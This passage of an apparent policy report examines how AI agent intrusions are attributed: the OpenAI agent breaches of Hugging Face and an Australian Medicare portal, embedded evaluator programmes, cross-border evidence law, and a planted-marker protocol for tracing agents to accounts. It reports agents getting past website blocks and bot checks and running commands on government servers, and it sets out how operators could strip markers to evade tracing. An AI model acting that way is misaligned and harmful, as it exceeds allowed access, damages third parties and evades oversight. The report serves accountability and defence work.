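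The victim's logs are the most obvious check on a developer's account. Hugging Face's logs contained the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI would have had to explain it if it had blamed Chinese hackers. But this check works only if the victim notices the intrusion. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected nothing, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about those intrusions without much risk. Its disclosure is the best evidence in the table that developers sometimes report against their own interest, although OpenAI's example had made it easier.

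Contractors and employees can contradict a false account too. Irregular knew about intrusions by several competing developers' models, and would have had no reason to protect one developer's invented story about a foreign state. The Information relied on unnamed sources for its story about Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*. Anthropic reported a fourth incident after one of its researchers had resigned over safety concerns. The resignation may not have prompted the report, but a company can't count on former employees to stay silent.

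Investigators can demand records that a company would not volunteer. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in October. The office's complaint says OpenAI reported losing control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the state's claims. Still, anyone who knew only about the Hugging Face incident would have had a very incomplete idea of how often OpenAI's agents misbehaved.

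A developer caught falsely blaming China for its own model's intrusion would be much worse off than one that admitted to an accident. It can describe an intrusion as a configuration error and fix it, as three of these companies did. A false accusation could lead the US government to retaliate, and US intelligence agencies would look for their own evidence before or after any retaliation. Once they found the truth, nobody would have much reason to believe the developer's other threat reports, including the accurate ones. These consequences should deter a well-run company, but they may deter less when a few frightened employees write the first account in a hurry.

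### When a rogue model is the better story

Developers may also have reason to exaggerate how much a model did by itself, because a break-in that needed no human help demonstrates hacking ability, which is a selling point. Fortune (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic said its new Mythos model was so "strikingly capable" at hacking that the company could release it only to a small group of trusted organisations.

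A developer can use the claim that its model acted without human direction as an excuse. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said that capable agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The transcripts support this, within the limits of what they cover. Bonta objected that talk of rogue AI had drawn attention away from the company, whose culture he blamed for the attack. People at OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and the level of monitoring, so the fact that nobody ordered the attack does not settle who was responsible.

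The other companies played their incidents down. Anthropic described its incident as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. Irregular said Meta's case involved neither an escape from a test environment nor a sophisticated attack. So there is no sign that developers always exaggerate. But saying "our model did this alone" may hurt a developer less than it seems to, so the claim deserves less of the extra trust normally given to a confession.

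Critics accused Anthropic of a motive like this over the GTG-1002 report. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the public was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" (rules that benefit established companies), as quoted in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. He said they aimed to scare people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

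Anthropic stood by the report and said some of its evidence was unpublished, but that doesn't address the charge about its motives. LeCun also had a motive, since Meta had released open-weight models that such rules might restrict. The campaign is also an odd example to use against open models, because the attackers used a closed one and got past its safeguards, though Anthropic could argue that it caught them only because the model was closed. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't by itself make China's involvement less likely.

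### What embedded evaluators could check

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. METR (2026) had worked under much tighter restrictions when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

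Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR was starting work under the new terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted content.

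METR's staff may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Without customer data, METR can't check whether the accounts in a case like GTG-1002 point to China. It could check whether Anthropic's own test models had attacked someone, but if Anthropic's lawyers ran the investigation, some of the most useful documents might be privileged.

OpenAI announced its version on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three other assessors: Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models, and Goodfire, which studies their inner workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising "deep access" to its models and systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the access that Sam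 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The assessors' terms differ:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitoring | The first phase covers that one run; narrower than METR had proposed |
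| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's part of the pilot comes closest to investigating incidents, because one of the claims it will examine is that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI during internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the publication terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. If an engineer told Apollo that a person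 had ordered an attack that the company was blaming on a rogue agent, Apollo could not publish this on the engineer's word alone, though readers might learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. It objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may investigate and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI.

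Evaluators also depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer they have other significant business with. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

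Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose earlier in development. This is right, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion. Access alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's own employees had seen the agents misbehave beforehand and misjudged it. Outsiders might have been less used to such behaviour and more willing to stop the test, but the published terms include no right to do so.

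The Federal Trade Commission's industry-wide investigation and the Senate's inquiry do not need a developer's invitation. The FTC can demand documents and compare them with a company's public statements, so it is better placed than an evaluator to find out whether a developer lied about a culprit. But it normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the public may learn nothing for a long time. A Senate committee can issue subpoenas and question executives in public, but senators also have political reasons to prefer one culprit over another. Both would need help understanding what they obtained, since the researchers who examined the Hugging Face transcripts found them hard to interpret even with OpenAI's staff available to answer questions.

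## The Medicare portal: evidence held in one country about an incident in another

The Federal Trade Commission and the Senate can make an American company answer questions, but other countries' governments mostly have to ask. Australia was in that position in September 2026, when OpenAI told it that one of the company's agents had broken into a government website three months earlier. The site belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme, Medicare, and lets researchers look up totals for medical services and drug spending. It holds no patients' histories or bank details, according to the defence minister, Richard Marles, quoted in the Cyprus Mail, so the harm was small. But Services Australia had not noticed the break-in, and the records of what the agent was doing there belonged to OpenAI, in California.

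### From the break-in to the Prime Minister's office

On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws a timeline from them. The intruder was an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of the public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. In the United States it was still 18 June, the date some early reports give.

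Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia seems to have noticed the incident at the time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing its agents' past behaviour and found the Medicare incident in a search of billions of evaluation and training runs. Its security team had a written record of the incident by 12 August. The team emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon in a daily sweep of that inbox, began checking its contents after the weekend, and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a security flaw. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

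About 92 days passed between the break-in and the Prime Minister's office learning of it. Up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it told anyone in Australia, and the last nine inside the Australian government. OpenAI attributed its 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister, objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox. An outside researcher who had found the same flaw would have used that mailbox, but OpenAI had more to report because its own agent had exploited the flaw.

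Services Australia had the intruder's name before it knew that there had been an intrusion, whereas Hugging Face had a long log of the attack but no suspect. On 15 September, Services Australia's staff confirmed only that the flaw existed, which made OpenAI's account possible. To confirm that OpenAI's agent had used the flaw in June, they needed the portal's logs from the morning of the intrusion or OpenAI's records. OpenAI's email offered "supporting evidence", and the company later said it was giving the affected organisations technical information. Whatever OpenAI shared with them, the Australian public had to take the attribution on the word of OpenAI and the government.

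### The hearing and the review

In early October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary inquiry. He said the company's response "was not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, and had learned that it was better to tell people early with partial information. By then it had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

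OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. No foreign police force could run that search, even if OpenAI gave it all the data, so it would need the company to identify the right run. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further incidents on Australian websites, but that assurance depends on how thorough the search was. OpenAI's first search for the Hugging Face transcripts had missed most of the relevant activity.

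The government published part of the results of its own review on 10 November. It accepted all 18 recommendations but withheld the report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place", a claim that is hard to assess when a company had to tell the government about the break-in. The review was also not independent, because the Prime Minister's department ran it with several agencies, including Services Australia.

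Two of the recommendations, both quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), could have opposite effects on how willingly a company shares evidence. One asks the government to explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses, which would give a company a reason to hand over the transcript. The protections would be modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what officials can do with information that a company gives them about a cyberattack. The other recommendation asks officials to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent", for a developer that did not take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. A company that expects prosecution has a reason to consult its lawyers before sharing the transcript.

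For now, companies decide whether to report an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to the inquiry and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A later section covers such laws.

### Was it a break-in at all?

Albanese told reporters that the agent had repeatedly run into "blocks" and found a way around them. Marles said it had chosen to "scale the fence", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, compared the government's account with copies of the portal's code saved by the Internet Archive. For more than a decade the portal had required no login. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page, but also a guest mode that signs in any visitor automatically.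 A script on the site sent everyone who used the live statistics service to the guest address.

Martin also found innocent explanations for two other details. The same script may have published the "internal file names" the agent saw. The portal had saved an image in a temporary folder whenever someone asked for a chart, which could account for the files the agent wrote to the server. If so, the agent may have only followed the site's instructions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the outlet it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

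OpenAI's email, which ABC News obtained, makes the innocent version hard to believe in full. The security team wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. It had read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. A chart image does not fit the description of the test file. Intruders often create a file and read it back to check whether they can write to a machine.

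Both accounts can be right. The guest address would explain how the agent reached the interface without a password, and the email describes what it did there. On that reading, the site left the interface open and the agent then ran its own instructions on a government server, which most people would call hacking. The blocks are still unexplained, since neither Martin's description of the code nor the published parts of the email mention any. They might have been error messages from the portal or refusals from the health institute's site, which the agent had tried first.

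A log of the agent's requests and the portal's replies would settle most of this. The portal's server should have recorded one side of the exchange and OpenAI the other, but neither side had released anything when Martin wrote in late September. Customer privacy is no reason to withhold the log, because the agent was OpenAI's own. Security may be a reason. File paths in the archived code suggest that the portal ran on SAS, a commercial statistics package that other organisations use, and a working attack could help people break into their systems too. Still, OpenAI or the government could remove the attack and publish the rest.

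Whether the site was open also matters in law. Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code punishes unauthorised access to data behind an access control system, but only if the person meant to get access and knew it was unauthorised. A guest mode that admits everyone may not count as access control, and if nobody told the agent to break in, there may have been no such intent or knowledge. No court has considered the question. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal crime report and had not opened a criminal investigation.

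### What outsiders could work out from public records

On 23 September, the day Albanese announced the breach, the research lab Transluce published evidence that agents had also tried to hack the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Transluce had not seen any of OpenAI's logs. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the public records of a security service that opens web addresses for its users and posts reports of what it finds. Agents that could not reach a site directly could ask the service to fetch it. Each request left a dated public record of the address, which sometimes contained the attack itself.

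The researchers collected about 30,000 scans, dated from November 2025 to September 2026, that may have come from agents. In three cases the agents tried to exploit security flaws after failing to get data by ordinary methods. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian institute on 20 and 21 June. The attempts were few and crude, and the researchers saw no sign that any worked, though they could not rule out successful attempts by other means.

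To connect these records with OpenAI, the researchers started from a swarm of agents that OpenAI had publicly confirmed was its own. In May, these agents had begun filling DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, with links and notes to one another. The security service's records showed agents seeking many of the same data sources. According to Willison, the agents on the wiki also gave one page a name that included "DataUSA", and the wiki activity fell to zero on 22 June. Traffic through the security service collapsed the same day. Cable and colleagues linked the attacks on Data USA and the Australian institute to the swarm, and left the third, on the university, unattributed.

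The shared stopping date is probably the best of these clues, because unrelated operators would have little reason to stop on the same day. Shared targets and tactics are weaker evidence, since different companies give their agents similar questions to look up. One of Transluce's later reports, listed in its *Incident Investigations*, found that models from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI had tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during runs of public benchmarks. Another describes agents searching historical newspapers through the same security service, but the researchers could identify neither the model nor the operator.

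OpenAI then told Martin that much of the activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating. Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had visited the US Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission websites to read public information, and that it was looking into an alleged incident at the Department of Education. Four days later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described failed attacks on the Department of Education's civil rights data and on Canada's national archive. Some of the evidence came from a Portuguese web archive whose page-saving feature the agents had used in the same way.

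The Medicare portal isn't among the three targets in the first report. The attempts on the health institute that Transluce found came at least a day after the Medicare break-in, so they can't be the failed attempt that preceded it. They do suggest that the government's first account of the other sites was too generous. Marles had said that the agents' dealings with the institute and two state bodies appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. The agents may have obtained only public information, but sending attack code to the institute's site isn't normal use.

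American researchers needed no warrant or treaty to read a public website, and from it they learned something about an attack on an Australian agency that the agency may not have known. But this method finds only what agents happen to send through a public service, and the researchers could attribute the attacks only because OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the wiki.

### Legal routes for a company's records

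OpenAI was free to send Australia its agent's log because the log concerned OpenAI's own test. More often, the log concerns a customer, and the law of the developer's country limits what the company can send abroad. In the Norwegian port case, the sentence asking for the berth schedules by Friday was in an American developer's usage log, and the rented server was in Frankfurt.

*Voluntary disclosure* is the simplest route. The main American law, the Stored Communications Act, lets communications and storage companies give a foreign government a customer's account details, but generally forbids them to hand over the content of messages. It is debatable whether conversations with an AI model count as messages. If they do, the developer could tell Norwegian police about the design studio in Toronto on the day they asked, but could not pass on the instructions to the agent without relying on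 an exception. One exception is consent, which the studio would probably give, since it had done nothing wrong and would want to clear its name.

If nobody consents, the police can use *mutual legal assistance*, in which one government asks another to gather evidence for a criminal case. Norway's request would go to the US Justice Department, whose lawyers would have to persuade an American judge that there was probable cause to search the account. The company would then send the records to the department, which would pass them to Norway. A review group appointed by President Obama found in *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013) that such requests took about ten months on average. Many records disappear sooner than that, so the police would also ask the developer to preserve the records.

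*CLOUD Act agreements* let a government send its own court's order straight to an American company, without going through a foreign judge or waiting in the queue. The 2018 US law that allows these agreements also lifts the bar on handing over content in response to such orders. Australia's agreement took effect in January 2024. It covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and an order may not target a US citizen, a company incorporated in the United States or anyone located there. The 2018 law also confirmed that American investigators can demand data that an American company stores abroad. If the port's Frankfurt server belonged to an American cloud operator, the FBI could get its records more easily than Norway could.

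Australia has the better kind of access, but it would have been of little use in the Medicare case. The police had opened no investigation, and the ordinary offence of unauthorised access carries at most two years in prison, which is below the agreement's threshold. OpenAI is also an American company, so Australia could use the agreement to get OpenAI's records about a foreign customer who had attacked the portal, but probably not OpenAI's records about itself. These agreements let a government get a company's evidence about others without the consent of the company's government, but that consent is still needed when the company itself is the suspect.

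The European Union's *e-evidence rules* began to apply in August 2026. A prosecutor or judge in one member state can order a company that offers services in the EU to produce data, wherever the company stores it, and the company must have a representative in the EU to receive such orders. A judge must approve any order for the content of messages. Cloud operators clearly fall under the rules. An AI developer may not, because a service that stores or processes users' data is covered only if storage is a defining feature of the service. An American developer that received an order for content could object that American law forbids it to comply, and a court would then weigh the two laws. Norway can't issue these orders because it is outside the EU. If the port were in Rotterdam, Dutch prosecutors could get the Frankfurt operator's records in ten days.

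Two treaties are meant to widen access to evidence held abroad. The *second protocol to the Budapest Convention*, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, would let police ask a company in another member country directly for a customer's name and contact details. They could get traffic data, such as the times and addresses of connections, through a faster exchange between governments. They would still need mutual legal assistance to get content, but governments would have to handle requests faster when someone's life or safety is in immediate danger. The *UN Convention against Cybercrime*, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, covers electronic evidence of any crime that carries at least four years in prison. Requests under it go between governments, so police can't go straight to companies. Human rights groups opposed it because a government could use it to pursue its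 critics if its laws punish criticism severely enough.

| Route | What it can supply | How fast | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | The company's own records and account details; content under exceptions | Hours if the company is willing | Anyone the company declines to help |
| Mutual legal assistance | Any evidence for a criminal case, including content | About ten months on average for requests to the US, as of 2013 | Countries without a treaty, which rely on goodwill |
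| CLOUD Act agreement | Content and account details, for serious crimes, about people outside the US | Days or weeks, by the British government's forecast | Everyone except Britain and Australia, as of early 2025 |
| EU e-evidence rules | Content, traffic data and account details from companies serving the EU | Ten days; eight hours in an emergency | Authorities outside the EU, and Denmark |
| Budapest second protocol | Account details from companies; traffic data through governments | About 30 days for account details; up to 90 for traffic data | China and Russia, which never joined the convention; needs five ratifications to take effect and had too few in early 2025 |
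| UN convention | Electronic evidence of serious crimes, through governments | No fixed deadline | States that have not ratified; needs 40 ratifications to take effect |

Every route in the table except voluntary disclosure depends on a criminal case. A government trying to decide within days whether a rival attacked it is not running a criminal investigation, and it may need the evidence most urgently before the police know what crime to investigate. Allied intelligence agencies share such information with each other, but they have no agreed way to get it from a company under another country's control. In practice, the government would ask the company or its government, with no guarantee of getting the evidence.

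### Between rivals

Australia and the United States are close allies, and the company in the Medicare case came forward voluntarily. If the agent had belonged to a Chinese developer and the portal to the US government, or the reverse, the two countries would have had much less evidence to work with.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The two governments seem to have announced only an agreement to talk, which doesn't appear to oblige either side to answer questions about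 an incident, preserve logs or hand them over.

An older agreement, made by Barack Obama and Xi in September 2015, promised more. Each country was to respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity and, as far as its laws allowed, cooperate with requests to collect electronic evidence. They also set up a hotline. The talks lapsed after 2017, and nothing obliged either side to resume them. A channel can be useful with fewer commitments. The players in RAND's exercises wanted China's help before they knew who was responsible, and for that they needed a phone number that reached someone with authority.

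The two countries do have a mutual legal assistance agreement, signed in 2000, but either can refuse a request that it thinks would harm its security or other essential interests. A request about an attack that might be an act of state is an obvious one to refuse. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. A Chinese developer that wanted to clear itself by showing the FBI transcripts stored in China would therefore need the Chinese government's permission, and the FBI would know that the government had seen them first.

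Even if the records arrive, the receiving government has reason to doubt them, however honest the company's engineers are. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so Washington would assume that Beijing could tell a Chinese developer what to hand over. Beijing has similar suspicions about American firms, as Lin noted, and the accusations of distillation will not have reduced them. Even a developer acting in good faith chooses which runs to search and which to send, and a rival government can't send its own people to check the selection the way METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

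Exchanging records also requires both sides to reveal sensitive information. An American agency that asks a Chinese developer whether a certain server or account is its own reveals that it found that server or account. If China ordered the attack, its operators then learn which of their tools to abandon. A developer that hands over a complete transcript reveals what its model can do and how the company trains and tests it. Each side is therefore likely to ask for more than it will offer.

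The requesting government could test a record by telling the other side only the date of an attack and asking which files the agent opened, in what order. If the reply matched the victim's unpublished logs, the developer would have shown that its record came from the real intrusion. OpenAI and Hugging Face did something like this by accident when they matched their records in July. But a state that had ordered the attack would also know which files its agent opened, so a match would not rule out that an order is missing from the record.

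For that reason, a government might give more weight to records that neither side controls. The agents that probed the Australian health institute left traces with an independent security service, and other agents left traces in a Portuguese archive. An official in Beijing could read those records as easily as one in Washington, without having to trust OpenAI.

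## Tracing an agent to an account: planted markers and agent identifiers

OpenAI and Hugging Face were able to match their records in July because the same stolen credentials happened to appear in both. Investigators can also create a match deliberately, by planting a distinctive marker where an agent will read it and asking developers which user's session it appeared in. Chocron and colleagues developed this idea into a protocol and tested it. Other researchers want agents to carry identifiers, so that a victim can tell immediately whose agent it is dealing with.

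### Planting a marker

Suppose the Norwegian port restores its berth schedule, and the agent returns every night to check for changes. The port tells the police, who have already registered with the main AI developers. The police add an invented ship to the schedule, with the booking reference QX7R2M, and set the server to record when anyone opens the file. The agent opens it at 02:14. An agent has to send what it reads to its model before the model can choose the next step, so the reference ends up in the usage log of whichever developer runs the model. The police ask each developer to search the requests it received around 02:14. One developer finds the reference and looks up the account that sent it. It can then warn the account holder or, where the law allows, give the police the account details.

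The narrow time window makes the search manageable because the developer doesn't have to look through its whole log. But the match identifies only an account, and in the port's case that account would still be the innocent Toronto studio's.

Developers can already put a statistical watermark in the text their models write, but at best this shows which model wrote it, and many customers use the same model. An investigator can instead pass a marker to the agent, so that it appears in the log that holds the account names.

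Planting a marker is easy if the agent accepts messages, as a chatbot or an automated scam caller does. Otherwise, investigators have to predict where the agent will go. That is easy if it polls one file every night or works through a company's machines in order. If investigators know only that an attacker prefers a type of target, such as small hospitals, they would have to plant markers in many places and hope the agent finds one.

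Victims sometimes already have a usable marker. Chocron and colleagues point out that a long enough piece of text the agent read will also work, if it is unique within the window. The port could give the police a line from its stolen customer list and the approximate time of the theft. This makes it possible to trace an agent that never returns, as long as the developer has not yet deleted the log.

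### Exact text and meaning

An exact-text marker is a string of characters, such as a random code or an invented name, that the developer finds by searching for an exact match. It is enough when the operator isn't hiding, for example when someone's badly configured agent is overloading a website. An operator who is hiding can use a program between the agent and the model to delete anything resembling a code or to reword everything.

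A meaning-based marker is a property of the content, such as an impatient tone, a topic the caller keeps returning to, or a web page that reads like a local charity's. The developer finds it with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the property. A meaning-based marker survives rewording better than a code does, because a reworded charity page is still about a charity.

Removing meaning-based markers should also make the agent worse at its job. An agent that defrauds people in conversation has to respond to their moods and worries, so a program that strips these out leaves it little to respond to. Investigators draw the markers at random from a long list of ordinary properties. Even an operator who has the list doesn't know which properties are in use, or whether the person talking to the agent is a victim or a police officer. To be safe, the program would have to alter such details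 in everything the agent reads. Exact-text markers can have the same protection if the agent needs them, such as the name of a file it has to open.

Some markers will still be lost, so the developer reports a session if it contains at least *m* of the *k* markers that investigators planted. Chocron and colleagues calculate how often an operator escapes by removing a fixed set of *s* properties from a list of *n*:

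chance of escape = sum, for ℓ from *k* − *m* + 1 to *k*, of C(*s*, ℓ) × C(*n* − *s*, *k* − ℓ) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and ℓ is the number of planted markers that the program removes. Suppose investigators plant seven properties from a list of 28, and the program reliably removes 14 of the 28. If the developer requires five matches, the operator escapes about 81% of the time. If it requires three, the operator escapes about 19% of the time, but more unrelated sessions will match by chance.

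### How many innocent sessions would match

The expected number of accidental matches is the number of model calls in the window multiplied by the chance that an unrelated call contains the marker. The table shows this number for a window with a million calls.

| What the developer searches for | Chance in an unrelated call | Accidental matches expected |
|---|---|---|
| A random six-character code, with 36 possible symbols per character | 1 in 36⁶, or about 1 in 2.2 billion | 0.0005 |
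| Three independent properties, each present in 1% of calls | 1 in a million | 1 |
| Four such properties | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
| Any four out of seven such properties | About 1 in 3 million | 0.3 |

The figure for the code assumes that each call contains only one random string that could match the code. If each call contained a thousand, the expected number of chance matches would rise to about 0.5. Investigators can add four characters to the code, which would divide that number by about 1.7 million.

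Properties are harder to fix because they tend to occur together. A page that reads like a charity's is more likely than most to ask for money and to mention volunteers. If the fourth property appeared in 20% rather than 1% of the calls that had the other three, the expected number would be 0.2 rather than 0.01. Chocron and colleagues measure false matches instead of making a general claim about this.

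### What the tests found

They tested the protocol on agents that chat, agents that read web pages and agents that hack. For the chats, they generated conversations in 21 harmless scenarios, such as customer support, and 21 malicious ones, such as scams, and put the markers in the other person's messages. Without evasion, the search found practically every exact-text marker, with almost no false matches. When a second model reworded the messages first, only about a fifth of these markers survived, although the model had been told to leave reference codes alone. With 20 meaning-based markers planted and seven required for a match, the search found nearly every marked conversation, and still found more than 97% after rewording. About 1% of unmarked conversations also matched.

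Web agents often simplify a page before the model sees it, so a marker can disappear without anyone trying to remove it. One study applied seven common simplification methods to 10,000 real web pages. Markers in the visible text survived more than 60% of the time even under the harshest method, while markers in the page's hidden code often vanished. When pages carried five meaning-based markers and a match required three, the search found nearly all marked pages, or 82% after rewording. None of about 7,000 unmarked pages matched when the search required two or more markers.

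The hacking agent had to break into 15 practice websites and retrieve a hidden string from each. The researchers planted unique codes in file names, page text, comments and elsewhere, then had a filtering program try to remove them from everything the agent read. About 77% of the codes in file names still reached the agent, and with the filter running, its success rate fell from 51% to 9%. This is the best evidence that evading markers makes an agent less effective, but the test used only exact-text markers.

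The evidence that removing *meaning-based* markers hurts an agent's performance is weaker. In one set of hacking tests, rewording lowered the success rate from 42% to 31%. In a later round, the results were too noisy to show a drop. The agent solved 46% of the unmarked challenges, but with markers planted and no evasion it solved between 21% and 50%, depending on how many markers there were. The evading program knew the full list of 28 properties and tried to change each one it found, yet a search requiring five of seven properties still found 84% of the marked sessions. So meaning-based markers probably work mainly because they are hard to remove.

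Both the hacking agent and the filtering program ran on a small open-weight model, much weaker than the models in the incidents this report describes. A stronger model could probably remove codes with less damage to the agent's work.

False matches are the bigger problem at scale. A 1% rate means one wrong session in a window of 100, but 10,000 in a window of a million. Even zero false matches among 7,000 pages is compatible with a true rate of about 0.04%, or around 400 in a million. In the later hacking tests, 3.8% of unmarked sessions matched, but these sessions visited the same practice websites, so ordinary customers' sessions might match less often.

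Requiring more matches reduces false matches but makes evasion easier. In another set of chat tests, the researchers planted nine properties and set the classifier to falsely detect each one in 0.5% of unmarked conversations. Against an evasive program that knew the list, a search requiring two matches found 92% of marked conversations, and one requiring four found 47%. If the errors were independent, requiring two matches would produce about 900 false matches in a million conversations, and requiring four would produce about 0.08. To identify a single account at that scale, a developer would need the stricter search and would miss about half the evasive agents.

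Chocron and colleagues therefore want the developer to rank the candidates and have people review a short list. Investigators could also plant new markers on several nights and keep only the accounts that match each time. With a 1% error rate and independent errors, three nights would reduce 10,000 false matches to about one. But the errors would not be fully independent, because an honest shipping company whose agent reads similar schedules every night might match repeatedly.

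Searching for exact text appears to take little compute. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching the log as tokens was about twice as fast as searching it as characters. A developer can also split the log among many machines. A large developer may have far more than 13,000 sessions in a window, so estimating the search time at that scale requires extrapolation, though a reasonable one. Searching for meaning takes more compute because the developer has to run a classifier on every session in the window. The developer could save some of this compute by reusing signals that the model computed while answering, but it would have to store them until the request arrived.

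### What the protocol takes for granted

The protocol assumes that the developer searches honestly and doesn't warn the customer, on the grounds that a developer caught cheating would suffer for it. This is reasonable when the company is asked to find a stranger, but less safe when its own test agents are the suspects, as at Hugging Face, or when it is in a rival country. Investigators could partly check the developer's honesty by opening an ordinary account, passing a marker through it and seeing whether the developer reports the account. This would expose a developer that wasn't searching at all, but not one that left out a particular account.

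The protocol works only if the developer has a log, so it can't trace an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machines or a business customer who pays for a service that stores no requests. Investigators also need either a chance to plant a marker or some unique text that the agent has already read.

Someone could use a marker to frame an innocent person. An attacker who recognised the port's invented ship could send the schedule to a stranger's agent, and the stranger's account would match too. The server's record of when the file was opened helps distinguish the two accounts, because the stranger's request would come later, but only if the search for matches covers a short period after that time.

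The same search could identify people who have done nothing wrong. A government could put a marker on an opposition website and ask developers which customers' assistants had read the page. Chocron and colleagues allow only registered authorities to make requests, and require those requests to be auditable. These rules would keep out private individuals, such as a jealous husband, but not a government that is itself the authority.

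### Identifiers that agents carry

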